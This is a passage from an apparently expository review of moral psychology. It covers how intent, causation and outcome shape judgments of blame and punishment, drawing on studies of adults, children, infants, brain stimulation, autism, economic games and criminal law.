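In the last experiment, participants judged the original moral dilemmas. The gap between acts and omissions was 1.34 points for punishment and 0.97 for wrongness. The larger gap for punishment is consistent with people seeing omissions as less causal, since causation affects judgments of punishment more than judgments of wrongness.

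### Direct and indirect harm

An action can cause harm more or less directly. Royzman and Baron (2002) asked 54 people to compare pairs of actions with the same costs and benefits. In one story, an official wants to stop a former alcoholic from getting the next available liver. The official can lower the patient's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20. In another, a parasite threatens a zoo that holds the last members of 200 species. The keeper can poison the animals that carry the parasite, which wipes out five species, or poison the parasite itself, knowing that the poison will also wipe out five species. On average, participants judged the more direct option worse (d = 0.70, 95% CI 0.40 to 0.99).

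In *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021) retested these two stories, the only ones of the original eight that Royzman and Baron had described in full. They again found a preference for indirect harm, but it was weaker.

| Sample | People | Transplant list (d) | Zoo (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Hong Kong | 46 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Online workers in the United States | 314 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

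The researchers also report averages of 0.47 and 0.46, but these include the original study. The American sample, by far the largest, suggests an effect of about 0.3. The Hong Kong students were taking a course on biases in judgment, which might have made them more careful to treat the options alike.

Many participants saw no difference between the options. The means and standard deviations for the American sample imply that about 55% judged the two ways of manipulating the transplant list equally wrong, while 30% thought it worse to lower the patient's score and 15% thought it worse to raise everyone else's. In the zoo case, about 40% saw no difference, 43% thought it worse to poison the animals, and 17% thought it worse to poison the parasite. Since participants compared the options directly, the figures don't measure how harshly people would judge an indirect harm on its own.

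The direct and indirect harms differ in more than one way here. Killing the infected animals is a means of stopping the parasite, whereas the extinctions caused by the other poison are a side effect. Royzman and Baron thought that people object to harm as a means because it is causally more direct, but they also found that people regarded it as more intentional. In Cushman and Young's non-moral stories, people judged means to be more intended than side effects but not more causal, which favours intent as the explanation.

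### Plans that succeed by an unplanned route

An agent can want and expect a harm, then cause it in a way they didn't plan. Suppose Jenny means to burn her partner through the metal, but her torch startles him and he puts his hand on a hot stove. Philosophers call this causal deviance. Some hold that she doesn't burn him intentionally, because the burn didn't happen the way she planned.

Pizarro, Uhlmann and Bloom (2003), in *Causal deviance and the attribution of moral responsibility*, tested whether people's moral judgments depend on how an intention leads to an outcome. In four studies, people gave less blame for bad results and less praise for good ones when cause, intention and outcome were all present but not connected in the usual way.

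A film can show how Jenny's partner came to touch the stove, but not whether Jenny planned it that way. If she had meant all along to startle her partner into touching it, the film could be exactly the same. An experiment that kept the events the same and varied only the plan would directly test whether people judge the two cases differently.

### How much difference one person made

A common legal test asks whether the harm would have happened but for what the defendant did. It gives odd results when more than one cause would have been enough to produce the harm. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a shotgun at them. The post-mortem found that each of the three wounds could have killed him. He would still have died if any one of the marksmen had not fired,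 so the test implies that none of the shots caused his death.

In 2004 the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure that avoids this problem. It builds on a definition of causation by Halpern and Judea Pearl, in which an act can be a cause if the result would have depended on it in somewhat different circumstances. An act's degree of responsibility for a result is

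1 / (1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the act became decisive. An act that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0.

Suppose a committee of eleven votes for one of two candidates. If the result is 6–5, each person in the majority is decisive, because a single switch would change the winner. No other votes need to change, so k is 0 and each majority voter's responsibility is 1. If the result is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch, making the vote 6–5, before any given voter became decisive. So k is 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

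| Vote | Other votes that must change (k) | Responsibility of each majority voter |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| 7–4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 8–3 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |

In the siege, each marksman's responsibility is 1/3, because the other two would have to hold their fire before his shot became decisive. These values don't have to add up to 1, since in the 6–5 vote each of the six people in the majority is fully responsible for the result.

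The measure concerns only causation. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the responsibility an agent should expect to bear given what the agent knows. In a firing squad of ten where one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which, the person with the loaded rifle has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. This definition accounts for what the agent believes but not for what the agent wants, which also affects how much people blame the agent in the welding story.

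The result also depends on what counts as one change. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers one voter with a single vote and another who controls 1,000 votes and may split them. The first voter's responsibility is 1/2, because splitting the 1,000 votes evenly counts as one change even though it moves 500 votes.

### Testing the measure in team games

Lagnado and colleagues review experiments that compared this measure with people's judgments of team games. In one, four teammates each estimated the number of triangles in a complicated figure. Under one rule, the team lost if anyone was off by more than two. As the measure predicts, a player whose error was large enough to lose the game got less blame when more teammates had also made such errors. But participants also put more blame on a player who was off by four than on one who was off by three, although either error was enough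 to lose.

*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) tested whether people divide a fixed amount of blame among everyone who failed. It used a team that wins only if players C and D both succeed and at least one of A and B does too. In one case, the team loses and A is among three players who failed.

- If only C succeeded, A would have become decisive if D had succeeded as well. One change is needed, so A's responsibility is 1/2.
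- If only B succeeded, A would have become decisive only if C and D had succeeded and B had failed. Three changes are needed, so A's responsibility is 1/4.

Equal division would give A a third of the blame in both cases. Participants blamed A more when C was the one who succeeded, as the measure predicts. But when all four players failed, participants blamed C and D more than A and B, even though making any one of the four decisive takes two changes.

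To explain such results, Lagnado and colleagues added a second factor, criticality, which is how important a player's success seems before the game starts. C and D are highly critical because the team can't win without them, while A and B can substitute for each other. The researchers showed 40 people the results of various games and asked them to rate player A's responsibility from 0 to 100.

A's average responsibility for a loss depended on how close A was to being decisive and on how critical A was. In games with the same rules, it was 48 when two changes were needed to make A decisive, 58 when one was needed, and 82 or more when A was already decisive. In pairs of games that needed the same number of changes, it was higher when A was more critical, at 54 rather than 31 in one pair and 66 rather than 25 in another.

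In one comparison, participants' judgments contradicted the original measure. In both games, all four players failed and the team lost. The measure assigns A a responsibility of 1 if the team needed only one success, because A is then decisive, and 1/4 if the team needed all four players to succeed. Participants held A more responsible when the team needed all four successes. Only the rules differed between the games, so a trace-based norm could reproduce this judgment only if the trace included the rules, for example because someone announced them.

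The original measure correlated with participants' ratings at r = .77, and a weighted combination of the measure and criticality at r = .90. Most of the improvement came from adding criticality. A combination that used the simple "but for" test in place of 1/(1 + k) did almost as well (r = .89), because the two gave very similar predictions for most of these games. The finer measure is still useful when a player has no responsibility under the simple test but people assign them some. The researchers fitted the weights to the same data, so the correlations may be somewhat lower for new games. Ratings also varied between participants, with standard deviations of roughly 20 to 35 points for a single game.

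If one person alone could have stopped an attack and didn't, people tend to hold that person more responsible than each member of a crowd who stood by. The original measure treats every bystander as fully responsible however large the crowd, since any of them could have prevented the harm. Criticality helps explain the difference, because a lone witness is more critical than each member of a crowd. In later work on groups, *Making a positive difference* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan, 2023) again found a close link between how critical a member seems and how responsible people would hold that member.

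Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013) point out in *Attributing Responsibility* that people sometimes hold individuals responsible even when their contributions made no relevant difference to the result, so making a difference can't fully explain responsibility. The team games leave out much of what matters in moral judgment, because the players all want to win and the only harm is a lost game.

### Wrongdoers seem more like causes

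Moral judgment affects whom people regard as a cause, whereas the team games treat causation as something people can work out from the events and the rules. Cushman and Young cite a 1992 experiment by Alicke about a driver who is speeding home and crashes on a slippery road. People thought the driver played a larger part in causing the crash if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present, although the cars collided in the same way in both cases.

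Breaking a rule has a similar effect. If two cars collide at a junction after one of them ran a red light, people call that driver the cause, although both cars were necessary for the crash. Kirfel and Phillips write in *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance* that a person who broke a norm seems more of a cause when two people's actions were both necessary for the result, but less of a cause when either action would have been enough.

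Alicke attributes such results, like the side-effect asymmetry, to people's wish to blame the wrongdoer. Other researchers think participants take "caused" to mean "is morally responsible for". Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argued in 2009 that norms affect which alternatives people consider. It is more natural to imagine the first driver stopping at the red light than the other driver stopping at a green one, so the crash seems to depend more on the first driver.

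The third explanation also covers cases with nobody to blame. People say that lightning caused a forest fire and seldom mention the oxygen, which was just as necessary but is always there. An experiment by Houlihan, Xiao and Phillips (2024), in *Contextual dependence of the Knobe effect*, also supports this explanation. They wrote eight stories about people who act for selfish reasons and foresee a side effect. The stories varied in whether the side effect was good or bad, whether the act broke a norm, and what would have happened if nobody had acted. When things would have turned out well without any action, participants saw norm-breakers who did harm as especially strong causes. When things would have turned out badly, the usual pattern reversed, and participants saw people who followed the norm and did good as stronger causes. A wish to blame can't easily explain why people give more causal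 credit for a benefit.

The agent's knowledge also matters. Kirfel and Phillips tested 29 published effects of norms on judgments of causation, intention, freedom and other topics, with 2,780 participants. In one story, a captain throws cargo overboard to save his ship in a storm. Depending on the version, the cargo contains his wife's art collection, stowaways he knows about, or stowaways he doesn't know about. Eighteen of the 29 effects replicated, including five of the nine on causation, although Kirfel and Phillips had altered many of the stories so that they could add versions with ignorant agents.

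Among the effects that replicated, knowingly breaking a norm changed judgments by an average of d = 1.25, and unknowingly breaking one changed them by an average of d = 0.44. Selecting only the effects that replicated tends to inflate the first figure, so the contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. These averages also combine all the kinds of judgment. For causation in particular, Samland and Waldmann had already found in 2016 that participants judged people who broke a norm unknowingly to be no more of a cause than people who followed it.

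Even people's judgments about who caused a harm therefore depend partly on the agent's state of mind. A trace-based norm could correctly identify every physical cause and still lead to a different conclusion than people reach about who caused the harm.

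## Evidence from children, brain studies and autism

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from adults, and their ratings don't show whether intent and outcome affect judgment through one process or two. Studies of children, brain activity and autistic people can help, because they may reveal cases where the influence of intent changes while the influence of outcomes stays the same. Such cases would be hard to explain if people combined cause and intent into a single conclusion before condemning anyone.

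Accidental harm and failed attempts are the most useful cases for testing how much people rely on intent, because intent and outcome conflict in both. People who rely less on intent should condemn accidents more and failed attempts less.

### Piaget's cups

*Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments* describes Piaget's best-known comparison, published in 1932, in which one character means well but accidentally breaks fifteen cups, while another has a bad motive and accidentally breaks one. Piaget asked children which character was naughtier and deserved punishment. Children aged six and seven chose the one who broke fifteen cups, and older children chose the one with the bad motive.

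The comparison makes young children look more indifferent to intent than they are. A child who cares about motive but slightly more about damage gives the same answer as a child who ignores motive. The second character also doesn't mean to break the cup, so the stories don't compare deliberate harm with accidental harm.

Piaget thought children could not put intentions first until they were seven or nine. Later researchers made the characters' intentions more explicit and the difference in damage less striking. Under these conditions, according to *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, children between three and five can distinguish intentional from accidental harm.

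Acting the story out also helps young children take intent into account. In *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments*, three- and four-year-olds watched live shows in which one puppet tried to help a character reach a goal and another tried to stop it. When both puppets' efforts had the same outcome, children of both ages used what the puppets had tried to do to judge who was nicer and who should be punished. A norm based only on outcomes would judge the two puppets the same, which doesn't match even the three-year-olds' judgments.

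Three-year-olds had more trouble than four-year-olds when intention and outcome conflicted. When children compared a puppet that tried to help and failed with one that tried to hinder and failed, four-year-olds judged by intention, but three-year-olds did not distinguish between the two. The helper had tried three times, but the hinderer only once. When the researchers had both puppets try three times, children's moral judgments consistently followed intention.

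### Naughtiness and punishment between four and eight

In *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) tested 293 children aged four to eight at a science museum in Boston. Each child heard one story about an accident and one about a failed attempt. In one pair of stories, a boy throws a ball towards the box where it belongs but breaks his mother's mirror, and another boy throws a ball at the mirror but it lands in the box. The children said whether each boy was "a bad, naughty boy" and whether he should be punished.

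The researchers counted answers only from children who could say what the character had wanted and what had happened. This excluded 28% of the four-year-olds' answers but no more than 10% at any other age. The table shows each child's first answer, before other questions or stories could influence it.

| Story | Called naughty | Said to deserve punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 34% | 53% |
| Failed attempt | 77% | 56% |

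Like the adults who rated the welding story, the children gave the outcome more weight when judging punishment than when judging the act or the person. This difference grew with age. To measure it, Cushman and colleagues added two gaps for each age group: how many more children would punish the accident than called it naughty, and how many more called the failed attempt naughty than would punish it. The total was zero at age four, 26 percentage points at five, 36 at six, 42 at seven and 46 at eight.

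Cushman and colleagues propose that children increasingly use intent because they acquire a new idea of wrongness based on it. On their account, this idea affects children's judgments of naughtiness first and later limits whom they are willing to punish. If children were only getting better at understanding other minds, or at considering two facts at once, the improvement should affect judgments of naughtiness and punishment equally.

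Two results support this proposal. In a mediation analysis of the accident stories, judgments of naughtiness accounted for 98% of the link between age and leniency about punishment, or 75% when the researchers used only the first story each child heard. In both analyses, judgments of punishment accounted for less than 30% of the link between age and leniency about naughtiness. Children were also less likely to punish an accident if they had just judged whether the character was naughty (30%) than if the punishment question came first (52%), but judging punishment first barely changed how many called the character naughty. Question order had no such effect on four-year-olds.

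The study tested each child only once, so it compares children of different ages rather than tracking how each child's judgments change. The youngest children may also have had trouble with the word "punished". In a pilot study, every four-year-old who understood the story called a boy naughty for breaking a mirror on purpose, but only 70% said he should be punished.

Children's judgments of failed attempts do not fit a simple shift from outcome to intent. When children judged their first story, about 70% at every age condemned failed attempts, while condemnation of accidents fell steeply with age (r = −.40). In the second story, condemnation of accidents no longer changed significantly with age, but older children condemned failed attempts much more often than younger ones (r = .43). Cushman and colleagues had not predicted this reversal, and they trust the responses to the first story more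 because no other story came before it.

Four-year-olds condemn a failed attempt to do harm but don't reliably excuse an accident. Cushman and colleagues suggest that this is because young children react to bad acts, such as trying to push somebody, much as they react to bad outcomes. A child who condemns an act whenever something about it is bad has no reason to excuse an accident, because it still caused harm. To excuse it, the child also needs the idea that an act isn't wrong if nobody meant or expected the harm.

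The first stories don't show whether older children give more weight to an innocent intention or less weight to harm, since either change would make them more lenient about accidents. To separate the two, researchers would need to test every age group on deliberate harms and on harmless, well-meant acts, but the main experiment included neither. Eight-year-olds still consider outcomes when deciding on punishment, which is better evidence that outcomes keep their influence.

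### Question wording and carelessness

Gavin Nobes and colleagues argue that earlier studies exaggerated how much young children focus on outcomes, partly because of how the questions were worded. *Intention Attribution and the Development of Moral Evaluation* describes a replication in which researchers asked preschoolers about a girl called Anne who accidentally hits an animal. Children went by the outcome, as in the original study, when asked whether it is okay for Anne to hit an animal. They were more likely to consider her intention when asked whether Anne is good, bad or just okay.

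The original question is ambiguous, because a child who says that hitting animals isn't okay may be stating a rule rather than judging Anne's accident. The order of the facts can also matter, because three-year-olds tend to base their judgment on the first bad thing they hear, whether it is an intention or a result.

The other part of the objection concerns carelessness. In 2009 Nobes, Georgia Panagiotaki and Chris Pawson varied intention, negligence and outcome separately in stories for adults and for children aged three to eight. Participants of all ages relied mainly on intention, but also judged well-meant actions by how careful the person had been. The researchers suggested that children assume a bad result came from carelessness, as adults seem to do with the leaf-pile story. A child who blames the boy for breaking the mirror may therefore think he shouldn't have been throwing a ball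 near it.

The objection about wording is weak against Cushman and colleagues, who asked whether the child in the story was naughty. The objection about carelessness is stronger. In one of their stories, an apple rolls into a boy's basket while he isn't looking, which is hard to call careless. But in another, a boy trips while running and knocks somebody over, and the researchers did not ask whether the characters had been careful enough. Even so, carelessness can't easily explain why the same children punished accidents more readily than they called them naughty.

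### Infants and the hill experiment

Some psychologists think infants evaluate others' intentions long before they can talk. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden character, the Climber, that tried and failed to get up a hill. One character, the Helper, pushed it up, and another, the Hinderer, pushed it down. When the infants could then reach for either the Helper or the Hinderer, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the Helper.

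The infants may have preferred the Helper for a reason other than its helping. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* argues that they associated it with an attractive event, the Climber bouncing happily at the top of the hill. In its experiments, changing when the Climber bounced shifted infants' choices. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that infants' preference for the Helper depended on whether the Climber looked towards its goal, which would show them what it was trying to do.

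Other laboratories have struggled to reproduce the preference. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice repeated a related experiment in which puppets help or hinder someone opening a box. In the original, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the Helper, but neither repetition found a preference that differed reliably from chance. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment using animated videos and advice from Hamlin. Of their 32 infants, 16 reached for the Helper. With a sample that small, the true proportion of infants who prefer the Helper could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

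ManyBabies 4, a collaboration of 37 laboratories on five continents, gives a much more precise estimate. Its report, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, analysed the choices of 567 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old. When the Climber was a character with a goal, 49.3% chose the Helper. When the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.9% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from 50% or from the other. If infants prefer Helpers in this experiment, the preference is far weaker than the original results suggested, or it develops later.

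The replication tests whether infants prefer a character who helps over one who hinders. It doesn't test whether they judge by intent when outcomes are equal, because the Helper both means well and gets the Climber to the top. The claim that they do comes from later experiments, including one Guglielmo cites, in which eight-month-olds preferred a character who intended to help over one who intended to harm. But those experiments also measure which puppet an infant reaches for, so the failed replication is a reason to doubt them until somebody repeats them on a similar scale. The findings about three- and four-year-olds don't depend on the hill experiment, because those children answered questions.

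### Disrupting the right temporoparietal junction

The right temporoparietal junction, a brain region above and behind the right ear, is active when people think about what others believe. In *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind*, Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007) scanned participants with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood flow, while they judged stories like the one about Grace and the coffee. The region responded to all four combinations of belief and outcome, but most strongly to failed attempts.

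A failed attempt is the only one of the four cases where the agent's belief is the sole reason to condemn. The result can't be due to the belief being false, because the agent's belief is also false in an accident. According to Cushman and colleagues, accidents increased activity in regions associated with mental conflict compared with intentional harm, but failed attempts produced no such increase compared with harmless acts. This fits the idea that people have to overcome a reaction to the harm before they excuse an accident.

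Brain scans can't show whether a region's activity affects a moral judgment. Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial stimulation*. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a magnetic field induces a current that briefly disrupts activity in part of the brain. In one of their stories, as described by MIT News, a man lets his girlfriend cross a bridge that he knows is unsafe, and she gets across safely.

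The researchers ran two experiments. Eight people received stimulation for 25 minutes before they judged the stories, and twelve received half-second bursts as they made each judgment. Both groups used a scale from 1 (absolutely forbidden) to 7 (absolutely permissible). In both experiments, failed attempts seemed more permissible when the researchers disrupted the region than when they stimulated a nearby control site. Cushman and colleagues reverse the direction of this result in their 2013 summary.

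The shift was small enough that people still condemned the man on the bridge. Rebecca Saxe, one of the researchers, told Medical News Today that the stimulation "doesn't completely reverse people's moral judgments, it just biases them". Stimulating the control site led to nearly the same judgments as no stimulation. In Live Science's *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation*, Young said participants also judged accidents more harshly, but this effect was less consistent.

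Later studies often find that stimulating the temporoparietal junction has some effect on moral judgment, but they differ on which cases it affects. In *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015) passed a weak direct current through the region on both sides of the head. According to the review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, a current meant to reduce activity on the right and increase it on the left lowered blame for failed attempts, which agrees with the 2010 experiments. The opposite current raised blame for harms that occurred. Because both sides were stimulated at once, neither result can be attributed to the right side alone.

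Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, note that stimulation sometimes affects mainly judgments of failed attempts and sometimes mainly judgments of accidents. They suggest that the region contributes to moral judgment in more than one way, and that different study designs reveal different contributions. This may be right, but small studies would also produce conflicting results if the true effect were weak. *Disruption on right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation affects moral judgment* (2021) also reports that magnetic stimulation has an effect, and that the effect did not depend on whether the stories were in the first or third person.

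*Breakdown of intention based outcome evaluation* (2023) points out that most of these experiments combine bad or neutral intentions with bad or neutral outcomes, so they reveal little about how the region contributes to judgments of good intentions. Newer work also examines how the brain responds when people aren't asked for a moral judgment. In *Rapid rTPJ-driven cortical interactions encode malicious intentions during implicit moral evaluation*, 66 adults watched clips of deliberate harm, accidental harm and neutral actions while doing an unrelated attention task. The researchers stimulated the region with single pulses and recorded the brain's electrical response. This can show how quickly the brain registers a malicious intention, but not how much the intention affects moral judgment.

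### Autism, brain damage and old age

Autistic people often find social interaction difficult, yet many autistic adults do well on laboratory tests of understanding others' beliefs. In *Impaired Theory Of Mind for Moral Judgment in High-Functioning Autism*, Moran, Young and colleagues (2011) compared the moral judgments of autistic and non-autistic participants. The two groups did equally well on a false-belief test and judged failed attempts to harm about equally, but autistic participants judged accidental harm more harshly. Non-autistic participants thought accidents less wrong than failed attempts, while autistic participants did not reliably distinguish between them.

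Since the autistic participants passed the belief test, they probably understood that the agent in an accident meant no harm but gave this fact less weight. The distracted adults who watched cartoons of accidents did much the same. If an innocent belief stands out less to autistic adults than an injury does, emphasizing the belief should bring their judgments closer to those of non-autistic adults, just as more explicit stories help preschoolers. If autistic adults instead hold people to a stricter standard of care, emphasizing the belief should make little difference.

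Autistic people may also judge by something other than intent or outcome. In *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment*, autistic children heard about two girls who use scissors without an adult. Margherita is only playing and cuts a small hole in her dress, while Lucia is making her mother a present and cuts a big one. A child can judge the girls by their motives or by the size of the hole, but can also say that both were naughty because they broke the rule against using scissors without an adult. A trace-based norm could give that last answer, because a film would show that no adult was there.

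Cushman and colleagues report that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for emotion, judge failed attempts less harshly than a comparison group does but judge accidents about the same. Both these patients and the autistic adults rely less on intent than their comparison groups do, but the patients do so when judging failed attempts and the autistic adults when judging accidents. This difference is easier to explain if excusing an accident and condemning a failed attempt depend partly on different abilities.

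Older adults seem to return partway to judging by outcomes. Francesco Margoni and colleagues reported in 2018 that people over 60 gave outcomes more weight, and intentions less, than younger adults did. Older people might find it harder to disregard a bad result, or they might expect more care from others. Comparing people of different ages at one time can't separate the effects of ageing from those of growing up in a different generation.

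### Small groups and uncertain mechanisms

A small experiment can reliably detect only a large effect. If each person serves as their own control, an experiment with twelve people has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.9 standard deviations. With eight people, the effect must be more than 1.1 standard deviations for the same chance. Across many studies, stimulating the temporoparietal junction has had only small to moderate effects on how well people distinguish their own mental states from other people's. If its effects on moral judgment are similar, the 2010 experiments had less than a 50% chance of detecting them, and any estimate large enough to reach significance was probably too high.

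Small samples are an even bigger problem for the claim that a group differs on accidents but not on failed attempts. A significant difference on accidents and a non-significant one on failed attempts don't show that the two differences are unequal, because the second may be real but too small for the study to detect. Researchers need to compare the two differences directly, which usually takes far more people than testing either one alone. It is hard to recruit that many autistic adults or patients with damage to one particular brain region.

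Even a reliable difference in moral judgment doesn't establish the mechanism behind it. The right temporoparietal junction does more than represent beliefs about harm. The review of brain stimulation also lists experiments in which stimulating this region changed how well people detected lies and how they resolved dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. Autistic and non-autistic adults may differ in how they read stories or use rating scales, as well as in how they think about intent. Magnetic stimulation has the advantage that researchers can compare the same person's judgments with and without it, whereas they can't randomly assign autism or age.

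## Money games and criminal law

When people rate stories, their judgments have no real consequences for themselves or anyone else. Economists and psychologists have therefore studied games in which players can punish or reward each other with real money. The consequences are much larger in criminal law, where a jury's view of what a defendant was thinking can add decades to a prison sentence.

The stories state intent in text, while the games convey it through the other player's choice. Players see that choice and the outcome that chance then produced. Because the choice is part of the trace, the games can provide evidence against outcome-only norms but not against a trace-based norm that takes choices into account.

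### The trembling-hand game

In economics, a player's hand "trembles" when a choice may not have the result the player intended. *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) describes a game in which one player, the roller, divides $10 by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. On the selfish die, four of the six faces give the roller everything, one splits the money equally and one gives everything to the other player. The fair die usually produces an equal split, and the generous die usually gives the other player everything.

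The other player, the responder, could add up to $9 to the roller's winnings or subtract up to $9, at no personal cost. Both players knew that the experimenters would carry out this response in only one game in ten, so rollers had little reason to fear punishment, and choosing the fair die would look like real fairness. Each of 30 responders decided in advance how to respond to all nine combinations of die and result.

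| Compared with the fair die or an equal split | Change in the average response |
|---|---|
| The roller chose the selfish die | −$1.47 |
| The roll had a selfish result | −$4.29 |
| The roller chose the generous die | no significant change |
| The roll had a generous result | +$2.54 |

A selfish result therefore cost the roller nearly three times as much as a selfish choice. Eleven responders reacted only to the result, 14 to both the result and the choice of die, and none to the choice of die alone. The remaining five added $9 whatever happened. An outcome-only norm could reproduce the responses of 16 of these 30 people, the 11 who reacted only to the result and the five who always added $9. It fits these responses far better than it fits judgments of the welding story.

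Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain this. When responders guessed which die the roller would choose, 28 of the 30 justified their guess by citing the die's most likely result. Even the 14 who took the die into account reduced their response by $4.18 when the fair die happened to produce a selfish result.

A responder who receives nothing may simply want to even out the money. To measure this, Cushman and colleagues had another 30 rollers use a single die that made all three results equally likely. Responders gave these rollers $2.17 less after a selfish result than after an equal split, although the rollers had no control over the result. The original difference was $4.29, so the remaining $2.12 appeared only when the roller had some control. The researchers conclude that people hold others accountable for results partly under their control, even unintended ones.

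The effects of control, intent and evening out the money add up to about $5.80. In a third group, where players simply chose how to divide the $10, selfish divisions lowered the response by almost the same amount ($5.77).

### Wages set by choice and chance

Charness and Levine (2004), in *The Road to Hell*, found that intentions mattered more than luck. In one version of their game, a student playing a firm receives $14 and pays another student, the worker, a wage of $4 or $8. The experimenter then flips a coin in front of the worker to decide whether $2 moves from the firm to the worker or the other way. The worker can leave things as they are, or pay $1 to raise or lower the firm's money by $4.

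| Wage chosen | Worker's luck | Worker has | Firm has | Workers who punished | Workers who rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | bad | $2 | $12 | 42% | 2% |
| $4 | good | $6 | $8 | 40% | 2% |
| $8 | bad | $6 | $8 | 9% | 14% |
| $8 | good | $10 | $4 | 5% | 58% |

The worker has $6 and the firm $8 after either a low wage with good luck or a high wage with bad luck. A norm based only on outcomes would treat these two firms alike. On average, the workers' decisions cost the low-paying firm $1.50 and earned the high-paying firm about $0.18. Only 62 decisions come from these two cases, and each worker made two decisions in the experiment, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But an earlier version with slightly different payoffs also produced a gap. Workers who ended up with $6 in that version punished 19% of low-paying firms and 3% of high-paying ones, and rewarded 10% of low-paying firms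 and 39% of high-paying ones.

Luck made almost no difference to how often workers punished a low wage. It mattered more when the wage was high, because workers were much more willing to reward a generous firm after the coin had gone in their favour and against the firm. This differs from the stories, where the outcome affects punishment especially strongly. The published version, *Intention and Stochastic Outcomes* (Charness and Levine, 2007), again describes a strong response to intentions and a more modest one to outcomes.

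### Moves made by people and by dice

In *Testing theories of fairness*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) tested whether people respond differently when nobody has made a choice. Two players start with 12 points each, and each point is worth one Swiss franc. Player A can take up to six points from player B or give B up to six, and the experimenter triples any gift. B can then reward A by handing over points, or punish A by giving up points, in which case A loses three points for each one B gives up.

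In one group, A chose the move, while in the other the experimenter determined it by rolling two ten-sided dice in front of B. The odds of each move matched how often people had chosen it in an earlier experiment, so that B had no reason to expect less generous moves from the dice than from a person. All 56 people in B's role stated in advance how they would respond to every possible move.

| Move | Average effect of B's response on A, when A chose | The same, when dice chose |
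|---|---|---|
| A takes 6 points | −8.09 | −1.43 |
| A gives 6 points | +6.55 | +1.39 |

Every B rewarded or punished at least some of the moves that A had chosen. When dice determined the move, 30% of Bs never did either. For each extra point that A gave, B's response improved A's position by about 1.2 points if A had chosen the move and by 0.3 points if the dice had. About a quarter of the response therefore remained when the move was unintentional, although this remainder was only weakly significant in the main analysis.

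Falk and colleagues also describe an experiment that varies the alternatives to a fixed offer. One player proposes to keep eight points and give the other two. If the other player refuses, neither gets anything. When the proposer could have offered an equal split instead, 44% refused, compared with 9% when the only alternative was to keep all ten points. Participants apparently judged the offer by what it revealed about the proposer. A film would show the same offer in both cases, so a trace-based norm could distinguish them only if the trace included the options available.

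### Why the games disagree

Replacing a person with dice removes both any bad intention and the person's control over the result. Cushman and colleagues object that such experiments therefore can't separate their effects. In their own game, control and intent together lowered the response to a selfish result by about $3.60, of which intent accounted for only $1.47. If the proportions were similar in Zurich, more of the difference between people and dice would come from control than from intent.

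The wage game avoids this problem because the firm always chooses the wage. But a low wage is a stronger sign of selfishness than a selfish die. Paying $4 instead of $8 costs the worker $4, as much as losing the coin flip. Choosing the selfish die costs the responder about $2.50 on average, assuming the fair die's two unequal results are equally likely. A selfish roll costs the responder $5 compared with an equal split.

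The source of the luck may also matter, because the roller throws the die but the experimenter flips the coin. Responders may therefore see a bad roll as something the roller did, while workers may see a bad flip as something that just happened. The hazelnuts similarly drew attention away from the poisoner who used poppy seeds. Researchers could test this by having the experimenter roll the die that the roller chose.

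Punishment was also free in the dice game, while workers paid $1 to punish and the players in Zurich paid a point for every three they took away. People who have to pay may reserve punishment for choices that anger them. Collecting all responses in advance explains less of the difference in results, because Falk and colleagues did this too, and in the stories about a child in a bath, seeing both outcomes side by side made the outcome matter less.

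People may also weigh intentions and results differently depending on the purpose of their response. Cushman and colleagues suggest that punishing an accident can teach someone to be more careful, if that person has some control. *To Punish or to Leave* describes a version of the dice game in which some responders punish or reward the roller, while others decide whether to play the next round with the same person. The researchers predicted that only intentions would affect the choice of partner, because intentions predict later behavior better than accidents do. They concluded that punishing a partner and leaving one involve partly different mental processes.

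### Two drunk drivers and two bad shots

Legal penalties can depend strongly on outcomes, as in the case of the two drunk drivers, Hal and Peter. Under Massachusetts law as Cushman describes it, Peter could spend up to 15 years in prison for killing the girl, while Hal would pay $250 for hitting a tree.

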